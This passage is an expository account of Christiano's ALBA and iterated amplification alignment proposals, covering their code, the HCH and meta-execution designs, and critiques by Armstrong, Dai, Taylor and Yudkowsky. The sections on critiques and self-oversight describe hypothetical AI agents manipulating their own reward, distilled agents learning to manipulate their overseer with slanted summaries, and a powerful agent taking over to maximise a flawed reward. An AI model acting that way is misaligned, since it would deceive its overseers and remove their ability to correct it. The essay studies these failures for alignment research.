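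Christiano's remedy was security amplification, which was meant to make bad inputs harder to find. He wanted each round to multiply the difficulty rather than add to it. Doubling it each round would make an attack about a million times harder after 20 rounds, while adding the original difficulty each round would make it only 21 times harder.

The method shows the agent only small parts of an input, using the pointers from annotated functional programming. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent fails whenever it reads the words "not playing solitaire". If different copies each see one word and report its meaning, the controller can work out the sentence's meaning without any copy reading the phrase. An attacker would have to write a message that leads the controller to compose the phrase itself. The controller can make this harder by varying its wording at random, even though it can't identify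 the dangerous words.

Misleading arguments are harder to handle, because someone eventually has to judge them. The controller can ask whether each conclusion follows from its premises, and then whether a chain of such steps should convince anyone. An argument could pass all these checks and still be wrong. Christiano found it hard to think of a plausible example and wasn't sure that such an argument should count as an attack.

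*Universality and security amplification* also attempts to measure the difficulty. Imagine that a person makes up queries at random, and let μ(Q) be the chance that they come up with Q. The complexity of the query, in bits, is

k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q)

The group answers a complex query by breaking it into simpler ones until it reaches basic queries that it can't simplify further. If the simplest attack on an individual is more complex than any basic query, the group breaks the attack into harmless pieces.

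The pieces tend to be simpler because many queries share them. "When did [a] happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. Christiano supposed that half the time the person thinks of another query and picks one of its N subqueries. If N is 16, a given subquery has a 1 in 32 chance of being picked once its parent has come up. Since 2⁵ = 32, the subquery is simpler than its parent if it discards more than about 5 bits of information about the parent. He said this definition of simplicity could not be the right one, but hoped a better one would support the same argument.

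He also considered how to test whether simple queries are safe. Ten people who each write a query every 30 seconds produce about two million a year. He thought that if they made some effort to write dangerous queries, they could find out whether 100 million (10⁸) random queries contain an attack. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ queries (about 27 bits) contain no attack, but unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits).

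This kind of security weakens skills that depend on seeing the whole input. A good translator can't fully explain how they turn a French sentence into English. If every copy sees only a few words, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the system may lose its French entirely and have to look words up in a dictionary.

Christiano later added that this way of dividing inputs couldn't provide security on its own, though he still thought the basic approach was plausible. Dividing inputs also addresses only the weaknesses that a learner inherits from its human overseer, not those that training introduces. It doesn't replace informed oversight when the learner is looking for actions that fool its overseer.

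*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, assesses this last danger for several methods that use one AI system to help align another. One is a later relative of ALBA in which each learner imitates the stronger system. The essay's subjective ratings put this method at medium risk, because the main system has a high ability to exploit its helper but a low incentive to do so. They put reinforcement learning from human feedback at high risk, because the incentive there is high. ALBA's learners also train for high scores, so on this point they resemble reinforcement learning from human feedback more than the imitation method.

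### Terms without a theory

Repairing the induction would require stating it precisely, but Christiano had no formal theory of "capacity" or "aligned". Nobody had said how to measure capacity or how to identify the ideally motivated system that serves as the standard for alignment.

By March 2017 Christiano no longer thought of capacity as a single scale. Without a single scale, a learner is clearly weaker than its overseer only if it is no better at anything, which is much harder to ensure with a throttle.

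The lemmas treat "aligned" as all or nothing, so they don't apply to an agent that is aligned on 99.9% of inputs, which is the most anyone could expect of a trained network. Christiano acknowledged that the error probability might grow exponentially through the induction and that dealing with this would take careful definitions.

A theory would also have to explain when harmless steps add up to a harmless whole. Suppose one copy of the controller answers "What does the user want?" and another works out which action best satisfies the first copy's description. Both steps are reasonable, but if the description is slightly wrong, the system is optimising for the wrong goal. Christiano thought the person at the bottom of the hierarchy would need to know which kinds of optimisation to avoid, and that good sense alone wouldn't be enough.

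He was also unsure whether his bootstrapping method added capability at all. He later made this doubt more precise. He called one agent reachable from another if a chain of agents connects them, with each agent no better than the amplified version of the one before it. An obstruction divides all agents into a lower and an upper group so that amplifying a member of the lower group never produces anything as good as a member of the upper one. For example, a controller that can't recognise an empty list will never find the length of a list, no matter how many copies of itself it consults.

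A single obstruction anywhere above the starting agent would stop ALBA there, and adding levels wouldn't help. Christiano thought people could look for obstructions without waiting for better AI. Human volunteers could take the controller's place, and researchers could compare the decisions the volunteers reach through short phrases with those they make when they see the whole problem.

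## The code and the redesign, from 2016 to March 2017

In the year after the ALBA post, Christiano turned the procedure into a program and redesigned its amplification step. By March 2017 he treated ALBA as one way to carry out a more general strategy.

### A program with the learning left out

Christiano put the code on GitHub under the user name paulfchristiano. In the README, he described the system as theoretical for now. He wrote the code to specify exactly how ALBA would work, using stand-ins wherever the procedure needs powerful learning.

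Most of the functions take one agent and return another:

- `ALBA(H, n)` starts from a human, H, and returns an agent that is supposed to be aligned with H but much smarter.
- `amplify(A)` turns A into a slower and more capable agent.
- `HCH(A)` runs A in roughly the environment of annotated functional programming.
- `Imitator`, `IntrinsicRL` and `TransparentHybrid` are among the stand-ins for learning algorithms.
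- `Memoizer(A)` memorises what A does.

`ALBA(H, n)` uses `TransparentHybrid`, a placeholder for an algorithm that learns from both imitation and reward. "Transparent" presumably refers to the overseer's access to the learner's computation. Imitation was new, since the February procedure used only scores.

Christiano had explained the appeal of combining scoring and imitation in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. Scoring suits weak learners, which are unlikely to fool the person scoring them, while imitation suits very powerful ones, which can copy a person successfully. Practical systems would probably be very powerful in some respects and worse than people in others, so he wanted the advantages of both. In ALBA, the overseer would supply examples of good actions as well as scores. A learner that copies these examples has less reason to look for actions that merely impress the overseer.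 Imitation also wouldn't limit the learner to human performance, because each new overseer is supposed to be stronger than the last.

In the README, Christiano wrote that the program had "deal-breaking problems", which he had marked in the code, and that it definitely wouldn't be aligned if someone used it with powerful AI. He expected to either solve these problems in the long run or find out that ALBA was unworkable.

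The README has no date, but the repository existed by 5 January 2017, when Christiano showed its address in a talk. The README's wording probably dates from October 2016 or later, because it includes the term "capability amplification", which he introduced in a post that month. Parts of the code may be older.

### A session at the keyboard

One version of the program, `memoizer_ALBA(H, n)`, does run. Christiano wrote that it works, "but good luck getting it to do anything". This version replaces the learner with `Memoizer`, which records what a person does in each situation and repeats it when that situation recurs. In a new situation, `Memoizer` asks the person.

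The person sees a message that may contain pointers to other messages, written #1, #2 and so on, and types a command. The commands `view`, `ask` and `reply` have the same functions as examine, query and return in the February design.

Suppose the first message is "what should be the answer to #1?" In a slightly simplified session, the person types `view #1` and sees "is #2 in the same country as #3?" The person then types `ask what country is #2 in?`

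This creates a new agent that sees only the question "what country is #1 in?" (pointers can have different names for each agent). The new agent has no memorised response, so the program passes the question to the person, who types `view #1`, sees "the city of Lyon", and types `reply France`.

Back in the original exchange, the person types `ask what country is #3 in?` A new agent again receives the question "what country is #1 in?" This situation has come up before, so the program repeats `view #1` without consulting anyone. This time the city is Turin, which has not come up before, so the person types `reply Italy`. The person can then finish the original exchange with `reply no`.

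The person typed seven of the session's eight commands. If the same question comes up again, the program can supply all eight. If someone asks about Lyon and Milan instead, the person only has to say which country Milan is in. The top-level agent never looked up the names of the cities, so its work is the same for any French city and any Italian city.

`Memoizer` can reuse steps but can't generalise, so it can't work out where Milan is, however many Italian cities it has memorised. It also avoids the most dangerous part of ALBA, because a trained network would produce an answer for Milan, right or wrong, while `Memoizer` stops and prompts for one. The running version therefore shows how the pieces fit together, but provides no evidence that a real learner would stay aligned.

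### HCH and meta-execution

In the code, `amplify(A)` is simply `Meta(HCH(A))`. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", and Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested giving it a recursive acronym. Christiano described it on 29 January 2016, a few weeks before the ALBA post. A person called Hugh has a machine that answers questions. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the same machine:

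HCH(Q) = Hugh's answer to Q when he can consult HCH

Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. If everyone asks 10 questions and the process stops six levels below the original Hugh, the tree contains 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁶ = 1,111,111 people. The full version never stops, so nobody can build it. Christiano used it as a precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment". He thought the definition had plenty of problems but knew of nothing better.

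He also defined versions that someone could build. In one, an algorithm predicts what a human would say after consulting the same predictor. In another, called max-HCH, a reinforcement learner maximises the evaluation of a human who can consult that learner. These systems can't be more capable than the algorithm they use. Christiano didn't know whether they would match it, but guessed that max-HCH probably could and the predictor version probably couldn't. He also saw a conflict between capability and safety, because a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect the human's interests.

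`HCH(A)` puts a trained agent in Hugh's place. The agents can also have longer conversations than in the February design, because their messages can include pointers to other agents, written @1, @2 and so on. An agent never changes. If someone sends a question to @7, the reply comes from a new agent, @8, which remembers the exchange. The questioner can continue the conversation with @8 or ask @7 a different question without the first one influencing the answer, because @7 has no memory of it.

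`Meta` adds a further step, and Christiano called the combined scheme meta-execution. The program presents copies of the agent with the question of what an agent in a certain state should do after receiving a certain input, instead of asking an agent to act. The copies work on this question with pointers to the state and the input. Once they reach an answer, the program uses further questions to get the text the agent should output and the state it should end up in.

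The program can extract even the text by asking very small questions. It asks for the first character, then for the rest of the string, and identifies each character by its number in a standard code. The letter "n", for instance, has the number 110. The program can ask whether the number is zero and whether it is even or odd, then repeatedly halve the number, rounding down, and ask again until it reaches zero, which takes 15 answers in total. This is slow, but no agent has to produce the whole output in one step.

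Christiano also replaced the February post's "many steps" with a budget. The first agent might receive 10⁹ operations, and each view or message uses one. An agent that asks a question must give the recipient part of its budget, and the recipient can return whatever it doesn't use. An agent that runs out must reply at once, though it may reply that it needs more. This limits the total work, no matter how the agents divide the question.

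### What repeated amplification can't reach

Christiano's post of 2 October 2016 defined capability amplification, the task that meta-execution was meant to perform. The task is to use a policy A to implement a better policy, A⁺, which may need far more computation. Christiano had previously called this "bootstrapping" or "policy amplification", but considered both names too broad.

The task also avoided the need to define good behaviour. A full statement of what people want would be enormously complicated, so Christiano proposed to define a change that improves a policy and then repeat it. For example, suppose A can't say whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person with 20 seconds asks A how to measure this, and learns to compare how much of each dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person asks two more questions and learns that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of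 salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. The person can then say that sugar is about six times as soluble, so A⁺ can answer a question that A couldn't.

To compare policies, Christiano wrote A ⪰ B if people would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation they thought might arise. A policy C is reachable from A if A⁺ ⪰ C, or if a chain of such steps leads from A to C. He wanted every policy to be reachable even from the empty policy, which never does anything. Amplifying the empty policy gives whatever a person can do without its help in a day, the time limit he set.

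The post also gives a small artificial example of an obstruction, a dividing line that amplification can't cross. In the example, a person's brain contains a random rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of binary digits. The only way to learn a string's value is to read the string to the person at one digit per second.

If amplification lasts five seconds, it can reveal the values for the 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 strings of one to five digits, and an agent could learn all of them. Amplifying that agent provides another five seconds with the person, which isn't enough to read out any of the 64 six-digit strings. Because the rule is random, the 62 known values give no clue to the others. So no number of rounds can turn an agent that knows the rule for at most five digits into one that knows it for six, although a six-second limit would make this possible.

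Christiano thought the importance of such an obstruction depended on what the missing information was about. Even a very intelligent agent might need more than a day with someone to learn what they value. He didn't consider this a serious problem, because an agent with only a basic understanding of human values could stay under human control, keep up with its competitors and learn more later. In the worst case, it would have to be especially cautious or risk doing something terrible in the short term.

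He found another example harder to dismiss, in which people who have never encountered calculus, and who each work for one day, have to write a very good textbook on general relativity. Possibly none of them can understand the theory in a day, in which case the understanding would have to be spread over many people who somehow still write correct sentences about it. The random rule is artificial, but many real subjects contain ideas that take more than a day to learn.

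HCH helps locate these limits. Under some simple assumptions, repeatedly amplifying the empty policy should approach a fixed policy much like HCH. If that policy can't do something, no number of rounds starting from the empty policy will produce an agent that can. Christiano thought capability amplification might contain the central philosophical difficulties of alignment. He also thought it was less tractable than his other research problems, and better suited to philosophically minded researchers than to machine learning specialists.

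### A talk in January 2017

Christiano presented the plan at a workshop for grant recipients in Asilomar, California. The schedule in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) puts his talk on the morning of Thursday 5 January and lists him as an OpenAI researcher, although his slides still gave his affiliation as Berkeley. One slide shows the start of a program that imports reinforcement learning as a ready-made capability and defines the function `hopefully_aligned_agent(expert)`.

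In the version on Christiano's slides, the expert first trains a weak agent through imitation, feedback or inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. The agent and the expert then "work together and think longer" to find better decisions, and the process repeats.

The redesign keeps the human expert inside the overseer. In the February procedure, the human scores only the first learner, and machines do the rest. The repository's `amplify(A)` also takes only a trained agent as input. Christiano's March 2017 account follows the slides and calls the new overseer Hᴬ, a human H with agent A as an assistant. H might deliberate for an hour and consult A thousands of times, and H's decision is then the output of Hᴬ.

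The change lets the human compare A's answers and reject any that look wrong. The overseer's final judgement no longer comes from a network that might have learned strange behaviour in training. But a human who consults a very capable assistant thousands of times can't check everything it says, and its mistakes become harder to notice as it improves.

It also requires much more human time. In the housing company's example, the human gives 5,995 scores at a minute each, which takes about 100 hours. If each score took an hour, the same number of scores would take nearly 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work, at every level. A builder would have to use far fewer scores or train a model to take over the human's part.

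Christiano's slides list five remaining problems: training an agent weaker than the expert, robust learning, semi-supervised learning, amplification that adds ability without losing alignment, and AI beyond model-free reinforcement learning. The list doesn't name informed oversight, though it is a large part of the difficulty of training the weaker agent. Krakovna (2017), in *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI*, summarised the talk in one line as using semi-supervised learning to reduce reliance on human feedback. That would reduce how much feedback ALBA needs from its overseers, but it wouldn't make them stronger or more trustworthy.

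### From ALBA to a general strategy

On 19 March 2017 Christiano published a new account of the whole scheme. He described ALBA as one implementation of a general strategy and wrote that the strategy was much more important than the implementation. The strategy has three ingredients:

1. Reward learning uses an overseer to construct a reward for training a weaker agent.
2. Robustness keeps that agent from turning harmful in situations unlike those in its training.
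3. Deliberation produces better judgements from more thinking, and capability amplification supplies it here.

Reward learning and robustness together take the place of ALBA's training step, and amplification again builds the next overseer. Starting from the human H, the sequence is

H → A → Hᴬ → A⁺ → Hᴬ⁺ → …

Here A⁺ is a new fast agent, trained by the overseer Hᴬ.

The strategy leaves open how each ingredient works. The throttle, a fixed part of ALBA, becomes one possible method. Christiano described an agent's abilities as roughly the overlap between what its overseer can do and what the learning algorithm can learn. If an overseer can judge letters and plans for repairs, and the algorithm can learn to write letters and play chess, the agent will be able to write letters.

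He also weakened the requirement that the agents be "aligned" to a requirement that they be "benign". A benign agent only has to avoid working against the user's interests, and it may be incompetent. In the carbon monoxide example, A₃ can be benign even though it books an engineer for Thursday, as long as it doesn't recognise the danger.

The weaker term doesn't require the agents to be useful, so Christiano needed two claims where the February argument had one. The first is that every agent in the sequence is benign. He again argued by induction that good reward learning and robustness keep each agent benign during training, and good amplification keeps the next overseer benign. Errors can still grow from step to step, a problem for which he had proposed reliability and security amplification.

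The second claim is that the final agent performs as well as the best reinforcement learning available. This requires amplification to have no obstructions below that level and to preserve order, so that a more capable agent never produces a less capable overseer. Training must also not lose any ability that both the overseer and the learning algorithm have.

Suppose capability is a single number, and the agents approach 300 but never exceed it, although the learning algorithm could support 500. Since there is no obstruction at 300, amplification must take some agent below that level, say at 290, above it, say to 320. The sequence eventually contains an agent above 290. Amplifying that agent gives at least 320, and training preserves this because the algorithm can support it. The sequence has then passed 300, which contradicts the assumption, so it can't stall below 500.

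The argument is less secure for the kind of capability Christiano had in mind, where each of two agents can be better than the other at some things. The sequence might then approach its limit without containing any agent at least as good in every respect as the one needed to pass that limit. He acknowledged that "capabilities" was an imperfect abstraction. He had not formalised either claim and wasn't sure anyone could do so completely.

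### One agent that oversees itself

Christiano suggested training a single agent that helps to oversee itself. This would avoid training a long series of agents, and it was closer to how people trained AI systems. One can also think of it as a sequence in which the agent at each moment oversees the agent at the next, and each new agent starts from the previous one's weights. The arrangement is close to max-HCH, and Christiano thought it more likely to be practical than a series of distinct agents.

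But the agent could learn to manipulate its own reward. Suppose A writes replies to tenants, and the human consults A about how good each reply is. A starts to recommend any reply that promises a same-day visit. The human trusts this advice and scores such replies 0.9, so training makes A promise more visits. If the human also consults A when scoring the advice, A can endorse its own advice. The false advice and the false promises then both earn high scores, and nothing in the training corrects them. Christiano called this an unattractive equilibrium, in which A manipulates the reward and the manipulated reward favours more manipulation.

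He suggested that the human sometimes judge without relying on A, or consult an older version of A. Programs that learn games by playing against themselves sometimes use older versions to make training more stable. An older A that had not yet learned to praise same-day visits could expose the problem. But both remedies bring back part of the original sequence, though possibly with fewer resources. An older version also helps only if it predates the manipulation.

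### A chance of up to 50%

Christiano saw "a very good chance, perhaps as high as 50%" that people could eventually use ALBA's basic strategy to train benign, state-of-the-art agents by model-free reinforcement learning. The estimate doesn't cover ALBA's particular design or the safety of AI as a whole. He thought the strategy would also work with techniques such as evolution, which selects among many varied agents and which safety researchers had traditionally considered very bad for control.

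The strategy applies only to the parts of an AI system that learn end to end. Other techniques would need their own aligned versions, and Christiano expected this to be especially hard for agents that build a model of the world and use it to plan extensively.

Within model-free reinforcement learning, Christiano now considered the largest technical uncertainty to be robustness, meaning whether training could make an agent reliably avoid harmful behaviour, even in situations it had never encountered. The conceptual problems also remained open, but he had recently given priority to building a practical implementation because he thought the work would now benefit from evidence about what works in practice.

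## What other researchers objected, and the replies

Critics began to question ALBA within weeks of its publication, mostly in online discussions where Christiano could answer them directly. They doubted that an agent would keep behaving well as its abilities grew, or that anyone could tell whether it did. Few argued about the details of training.

### Overseers who suspect a simulation

In March 2016, a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, suspected that ALBA shared a weakness with one of Christiano's earlier proposals. That proposal based an AI's behaviour on what a human would do in a long and bizarre hypothetical. A person in that position might conclude that they existed only in a simulation, and give in to blackmail from whoever they imagined was running it.

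Christiano first answered that ALBA depends only on how people would behave in the real world. But the learner has to anticipate its overseer's judgement in a huge number of cases, and some may be so odd that a person facing one would doubt it was real. With the 5,995 human scores in the housing company's example, a situation that arises once in a billion cases has only about a 6 in a million chance of reaching a real person, so anyone in it would have some reason to think they were simulated. Christiano agreed that this was a problem for ALBA. His earlier schemes had limited how improbable the human's situation could become, but ALBA's recursive structure has no such limit, and he hadn't thought about this explicitly.

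Christiano suggested giving the overseer a button to press whenever a situation seems so weird that it is probably simulated. The designers would then search for situations that make people press the button, and put real people in them unusually often. If they succeeded, being in such a situation would no longer be evidence of a simulation. Christiano didn't expect the published version of ALBA to cope with the problem, but he saw a clear path to fixing it. ALBA already needs a search for rare inputs that cause failures, and this fix adds another, in which the component that might fail is the human.

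### Questions the user hasn't answered yet

In the same discussion, the cryptographer Wei Dai raised a broader doubt. An aligned AI has to defer to its user's eventual judgement on philosophical questions and handle its uncertainty sensibly until then. Dai thought it would be very hard to train an AI to do this, especially with ALBA, where the first agent is less capable than a human but still has to help train the next. He guessed that very few people, and probably none, could oversee such a process successfully.

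Christiano hoped that about as many people would be able to use a working scheme as can learn to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. He compared the AI to an employee who is bad at philosophy but thinks 100 times faster than his employer, and said the employee could still pass philosophical questions on. Dai replied that the employee would first have to recognise those questions, and that most people have little idea that they should feel uncertain about ethics or about what counts as evidence.

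Dai then imagined an AI that receives a proposal from a trading partner to merge their two AI systems. The proposal includes a new design, arguments that the design is safer, more efficient and fair to both owners, and a warning that every second of delay weakens the user's bargaining position. The AI finds no obvious flaw but can't evaluate some of the arguments, so it asks its user for guidance. It also advises the user not to read the arguments, because a superintelligent AI wrote them and they might be manipulative.

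Christiano replied that if the strongest learners can learn good enough answers to such questions, people can give their guidance during training, on examples prepared in advance, so nobody has to decide in a hurry. If the learners can't, he thought other approaches would also have trouble avoiding the time pressure. He also considered philosophical progress and AI control separate problems, so that solving both would be at most twice as good as solving the more important one.

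The separation is reasonable for questions that can wait. It works less well for the merger, where a philosophical mistake could cause the user to lose control of the AI. Christiano acknowledged that bargaining might be an exception, and said he hadn't previously thought of it as a source of competitive advantage.

### What "aligned" means for a stronger agent

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that "aligned" has no meaning apart from an agent's capacity. He thought ALBA might do well in practice but didn't see how an agent could gain capacity and stay "aligned" in the same sense. His example follows ALBA's sequence:

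1. Let r be a reward that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances, and in a few unusual ones that people have thought of.
2. The human, B₀, trains A₁ with a reward r₁. The stronger system B₁ then computes a reward r₂ for A₂, and so on.
3. If nobody seeks out more exotic test cases, the best anyone can hope for is that r₁, r₂, r₃, … approach r.
4. Eventually some Aₙ is powerful enough to take over. Its overseer, Bₙ₋₁, fully agrees with this, because the two have the same objective.
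5. Aₙ pushes the world into extraordinary circumstances and maximises r there, with results that are probably disastrous for people.

Suppose r is the share of the housing company's tenants who say they are satisfied. An agent that can only answer messages raises r by getting radiators repaired. An agent that controls all the housing in the city could raise it by evicting everyone likely to complain. Armstrong said that in one sense the failure happened at Aₙ, and in another sense at A₁ or even at the human, because r was never suitable for an agent with that much power.

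Christiano thought it was very reasonable to question his abstractions, and called them a likely place for his entire approach to break down. But he defended an informal meaning of "aligned" that doesn't refer to r: an agent is aligned if it is trying its best to do what people want. If people can see that maximising r would harm them, and Bₙ₋₁ still gives Aₙ that objective, then Bₙ₋₁ has already failed to do its best for them. An agent can try to do what people want without a complete theory of human values. Christiano said that he could sincerely try to help an alien get what it wanted even if his mind and the alien's had nothing in common.

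Another commenter pointed out that each of ALBA's learners maximises only its next score, so all its long-term planning has to come from its overseer. If the overseer understands only ordinary circumstances, the learner should be incompetent in extraordinary ones. This makes Armstrong's fifth step less likely but doesn't rule it out, because an overseer might know how to get things done in extraordinary circumstances without knowing what people would want in them.

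The disagreement was about generalisation. Christiano gave an ordinary supervised learner as an example of an agent that tries to do what he wants but might fail catastrophically in situations it hadn't seen. Armstrong replied that this probably summarised his whole objection. Christiano saw it as a separate problem, because an agent trained on the correct reward could fail in the same way. Armstrong didn't accept the separation, because he thought ALBA was needlessly complicated if nothing was wrong with the reward.

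Christiano's definition answers the claim that alignment can't be passed from a weaker agent to a stronger one even in principle. But he meant the definition to apply to every input, including those in Armstrong's extraordinary world, and he had no method that would guarantee that a trained network met it on all of them.

### Tasks, powers and summaries

Armstrong, in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), restated the objection for the later version of the scheme, in which a human H works with copies of the latest agent at every level. He argued that alignment is nearly always conditional. A spam filter is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends messages and who receives them. Let Tₙ be the tasks that Aₙ attempts and Pₙ the set of policies it can choose from. Armstrong accepted that some process could probably ensure the following:

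if Aₙ is aligned on Tₙ using Pₙ, then Aₙ₊₁ is aligned on Tₙ using Pₙ

But Aₙ₊₁ is meant to do more than its predecessor, so the scheme needs it to be aligned on the new tasks Tₙ₊₁ when using the new options Pₙ₊₁. Alignment on the old tasks with the old options doesn't guarantee this.

Dividing the work makes the problem harder because the copies lack context. A copy that plans a car journey may need to know whether it can run over a pigeon, and the answer changes if the bird is the last male passenger pigeon. Each copy would need either the full context, which defeats the purpose of dividing the work, or a complete list of the trade-offs it might face.

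At high levels, H also has to rely on the agents to summarise information and predict the results of policies. Armstrong thought that whoever writes the summaries can push H towards almost any decision, even without lying. A shared bias among the agents would be enough, without any conspiracy, and selection could produce that bias by accident. If H asks many copies for a plan and stops as soon as one looks good, distillation favours agents that quickly produce plans H will accept. Armstrong expected such agents to become extremely good at manipulating H within a few levels.

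This could happen within a few levels. In an invented example, 1% of plans are manipulative at first, and H accepts 90% of those but only 30% of the honest ones. If each new agent produces plans in the proportions that H accepted, the odds of a manipulative plan triple at every level. They start at 1 to 99 and reach 81 to 99 after four levels, when 45% of plans are manipulative. H would have to notice the trend with the help of the same agents.

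Commenters replied with Christiano's idea of corrigibility. A corrigible agent tries to help its user and keep the user in control, which doesn't require a complete list of the user's values. The hope is that corrigibility is easier to learn than values and more tolerant of errors, since a slightly imperfect helper may still accept correction, while an agent with slightly wrong values has a reason to resist it. The commenter who explained this warned that the advantage might not be real, and that the scheme wouldn't work if H were a religious fanatic with no interest in keeping the user in control.

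Corrigibility makes the missing context less dangerous, because a copy that is unsure can ask. It helps much less with selection. A preference for plans that look helpful can corrupt a corrigible agent as easily as any other, unless the overseer can distinguish plans that help from plans that only look helpful. Making that distinction is the informed oversight problem.

### Jessica Taylor on plausibility and proof

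Jessica Taylor had worked on informed oversight at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). After leaving, she wrote in *Current thoughts on Paul Christiano's research agenda* (2017) that ALBA had significantly improved her understanding of alignment, but that she found it very difficult to develop further.

ALBA rests on plausibility arguments. It is plausible that amplification and informed oversight work, and that red teams can find a learner's failures before they matter. But people who find a claim plausible don't usually have a detailed model of why it would be true, and without such a model there is nothing to prove.

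Taylor also argued that the parts of ALBA are hard to analyze formally. Showing that amplification works would require a model of humans as reasoners with limited computing power. She knew of no model of agents under which a scheme like HCH would work, and even with one it would be hard to show that humans fit it. Informed oversight needs a similar model, and an analysis of red teams has to compare their abilities with the learner's. She attributed much of the difficulty to a mismatch between the systems ALBA aligns, which learn from feedback, and the humans it depends on, who deliberate. Nobody can fully explain deliberation as a response to feedback. In philosophy, for example, the person giving the feedback must already have some way of judging arguments.

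For the same reason, she thought ALBA could match only those competitors whose power comes from learning. A rival might instead copy the organisation of the human brain or build a reasoner from an explicit theory of reasoning. Christiano replied that learning was the dominant part of powerful AI and posed much harder safety problems than the alternatives. When he tried to analyse those alternatives, learning was also where he got stuck. He thought adding search and planning to ALBA would be straightforward if security amplification worked.

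Christiano mostly agreed with Taylor's description of his position but was more optimistic about theory. He thought people could analyse all three components in terms of optimisation power, without a full model of limited reasoners. For amplification, he wanted an argument from plausible empirical assumptions, with very good evidence for each, and didn't expect a formal proof. This would be a reasonable standard in most of engineering, but in 2017 he had neither the argument nor the evidence.

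### Trusting a process nobody fully understands

A commenter on Taylor's post asked what could justify confidence in such a process. One possibility is to understand what ideal reasoning is and why a given algorithm approximates it, but the commenter thought this couldn't be done if the process contains an opaque component such as a trained network. The other possibility is to define ideal reasoning by its results, as whatever a group of people would conclude in a safe and supportive environment, and then show that meta-execution reaches similar conclusions. But nobody can collect the final results of a long philosophical inquiry in advance, and even a good match on known questions might leave bad exceptions undetected.

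Christiano answered that an aligned AI only has to be competent and help people stay in control while they reflect in whatever way they prefer. It doesn't have to reach the conclusions that they would reach after ideal reflection. Experiments can test competence. As for keeping people in control, he hoped to show that the process of deliberation gets smarter without introducing harmful optimisation.

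He compared the AI to a toaster. He said he would use a toaster that a less capable engineer built while he watched, as long as it made toast, without needing a philosophical theory of how engineers think. He would also trust his future self after that self had read someone else's textbook on relativity.

The commenter replied that people have a lot of experience with textbooks, and that no one around them is clever enough to exploit a textbook's subtle mistakes. An AI surrounded by other superintelligent systems would need stronger assurances. Another objection, specific to meta-execution, was that hearing an argument changes a person's mind in ways they can't fully put into words. A process that discards everything its workers can't write down, every ten minutes or every day, might never develop ideas the way a single mind would over years.

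Christiano's narrower goal gives him less to prove, because two processes can reach different conclusions and both leave people in control. But the point about forgetting also applies to competence. Ideas that workers can't write down could obstruct amplification, and short tests might not detect this because the losses would become large only over long inquiries.

### What to remember between episodes

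ALBA treats every action as a separate episode, so someone has to judge which information is worth keeping for later episodes. *ALBA requires incremental design of good long-term memory systems* argues that most of the alignment problem may be hidden in this judgment. An operator can store all of a robot's photographs, but storing the results of all possible computations would require running them all, so the operator has to know which ones will be useful.

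In the worst case, what the operators should store depends on how the particular AI thinks, just as two students preparing for the same exam may take notes that are of little use to each other. If the operators are unsure which of several designs they will use, they could store what each one needs, but this could multiply the amount stored by up to the number of designs.

Grouping episodes into longer blocks means that information has to pass from one block to the next less often, but it increases the work of oversight. Suppose good performance over n episodes requires the overseer to score about n^(2/3) of them, the rate that applies when observing each reward incurs a penalty. With blocks of k episodes, the overseer scores (n/k)^(2/3) blocks, and each takes k times as long. Total scoring time rises by a factor of k^(1/3), or tenfold for blocks of 1,000. Longer blocks can also give the agent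 an incentive to answer one question in a way that makes the next one easier.

ALBA's levels help somewhat, because each agent can help decide what its stronger successor should store. A comment under the note added that ALBA only needs a memory good enough for it to match the competing AI and stay corrigible, not the best possible one. It can match the competitor by using a benign version of the same memory mechanism, and it may need almost no memory to stay corrigible.

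The approach in that comment removes the need to predict which computations will be useful, but making the mechanism benign is still difficult if only the competitor's own network can interpret what it stores.

### Honest workers in a machine they don't understand

The most detailed critique came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. His *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) addressed ALBA together with iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), which was by then the name for the general scheme. He warned that he might have misunderstood the scheme. The published version includes Christiano's replies between Yudkowsky's paragraphs.

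Yudkowsky began with the principle that a system of aligned parts need not be aligned. John Searle had imagined a room in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The room answers in fluent Chinese, but the person inside doesn't understand the conversation and couldn't use the room to order the food they like. In the same way, good people could carry out the steps of a large computation without their goodness influencing the result. Even if they were free to depart from the rules, they wouldn't know when to do so. An amplified agent made of people who each work for one day and pass messages to strangers seemed to Yudkowsky to be such a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

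Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error (its second derivatives) without computing all of it. He imagined workers who each know arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and then stop for good. He didn't see how any number of them could invent the method, unless they were blindly running the program of a much smarter AI. If none of them understands the method, none can tell whether the system is using it for good or ill.

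The workers might instead set up a search for whatever earns their approval. Yudkowsky expected that a search much smarter than the workers would find ways to manipulate them.

Christiano replied that he had never relied on the claim that aligned parts make an aligned whole. "Unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens", he wrote; it comes from specific optimisation pressures in a system. He planned to build weak agents that do no harmful optimisation internally, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents could still set up a harmful search, and that amplification works only if there is a way to improve without such a search. He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can divide up intellectual work, and he proposed to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

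This reply is the best answer to the principle, because Searle's room shows only that good behaviour in the parts may not carry over to the whole, not what would make the whole behave badly. But the workers also need a test for harmful optimisation that they can apply to steps they may not understand, and Christiano had no such test. Hessian-free optimisation is also a harder case for him than the length of a list, where every phrase makes sense by itself.

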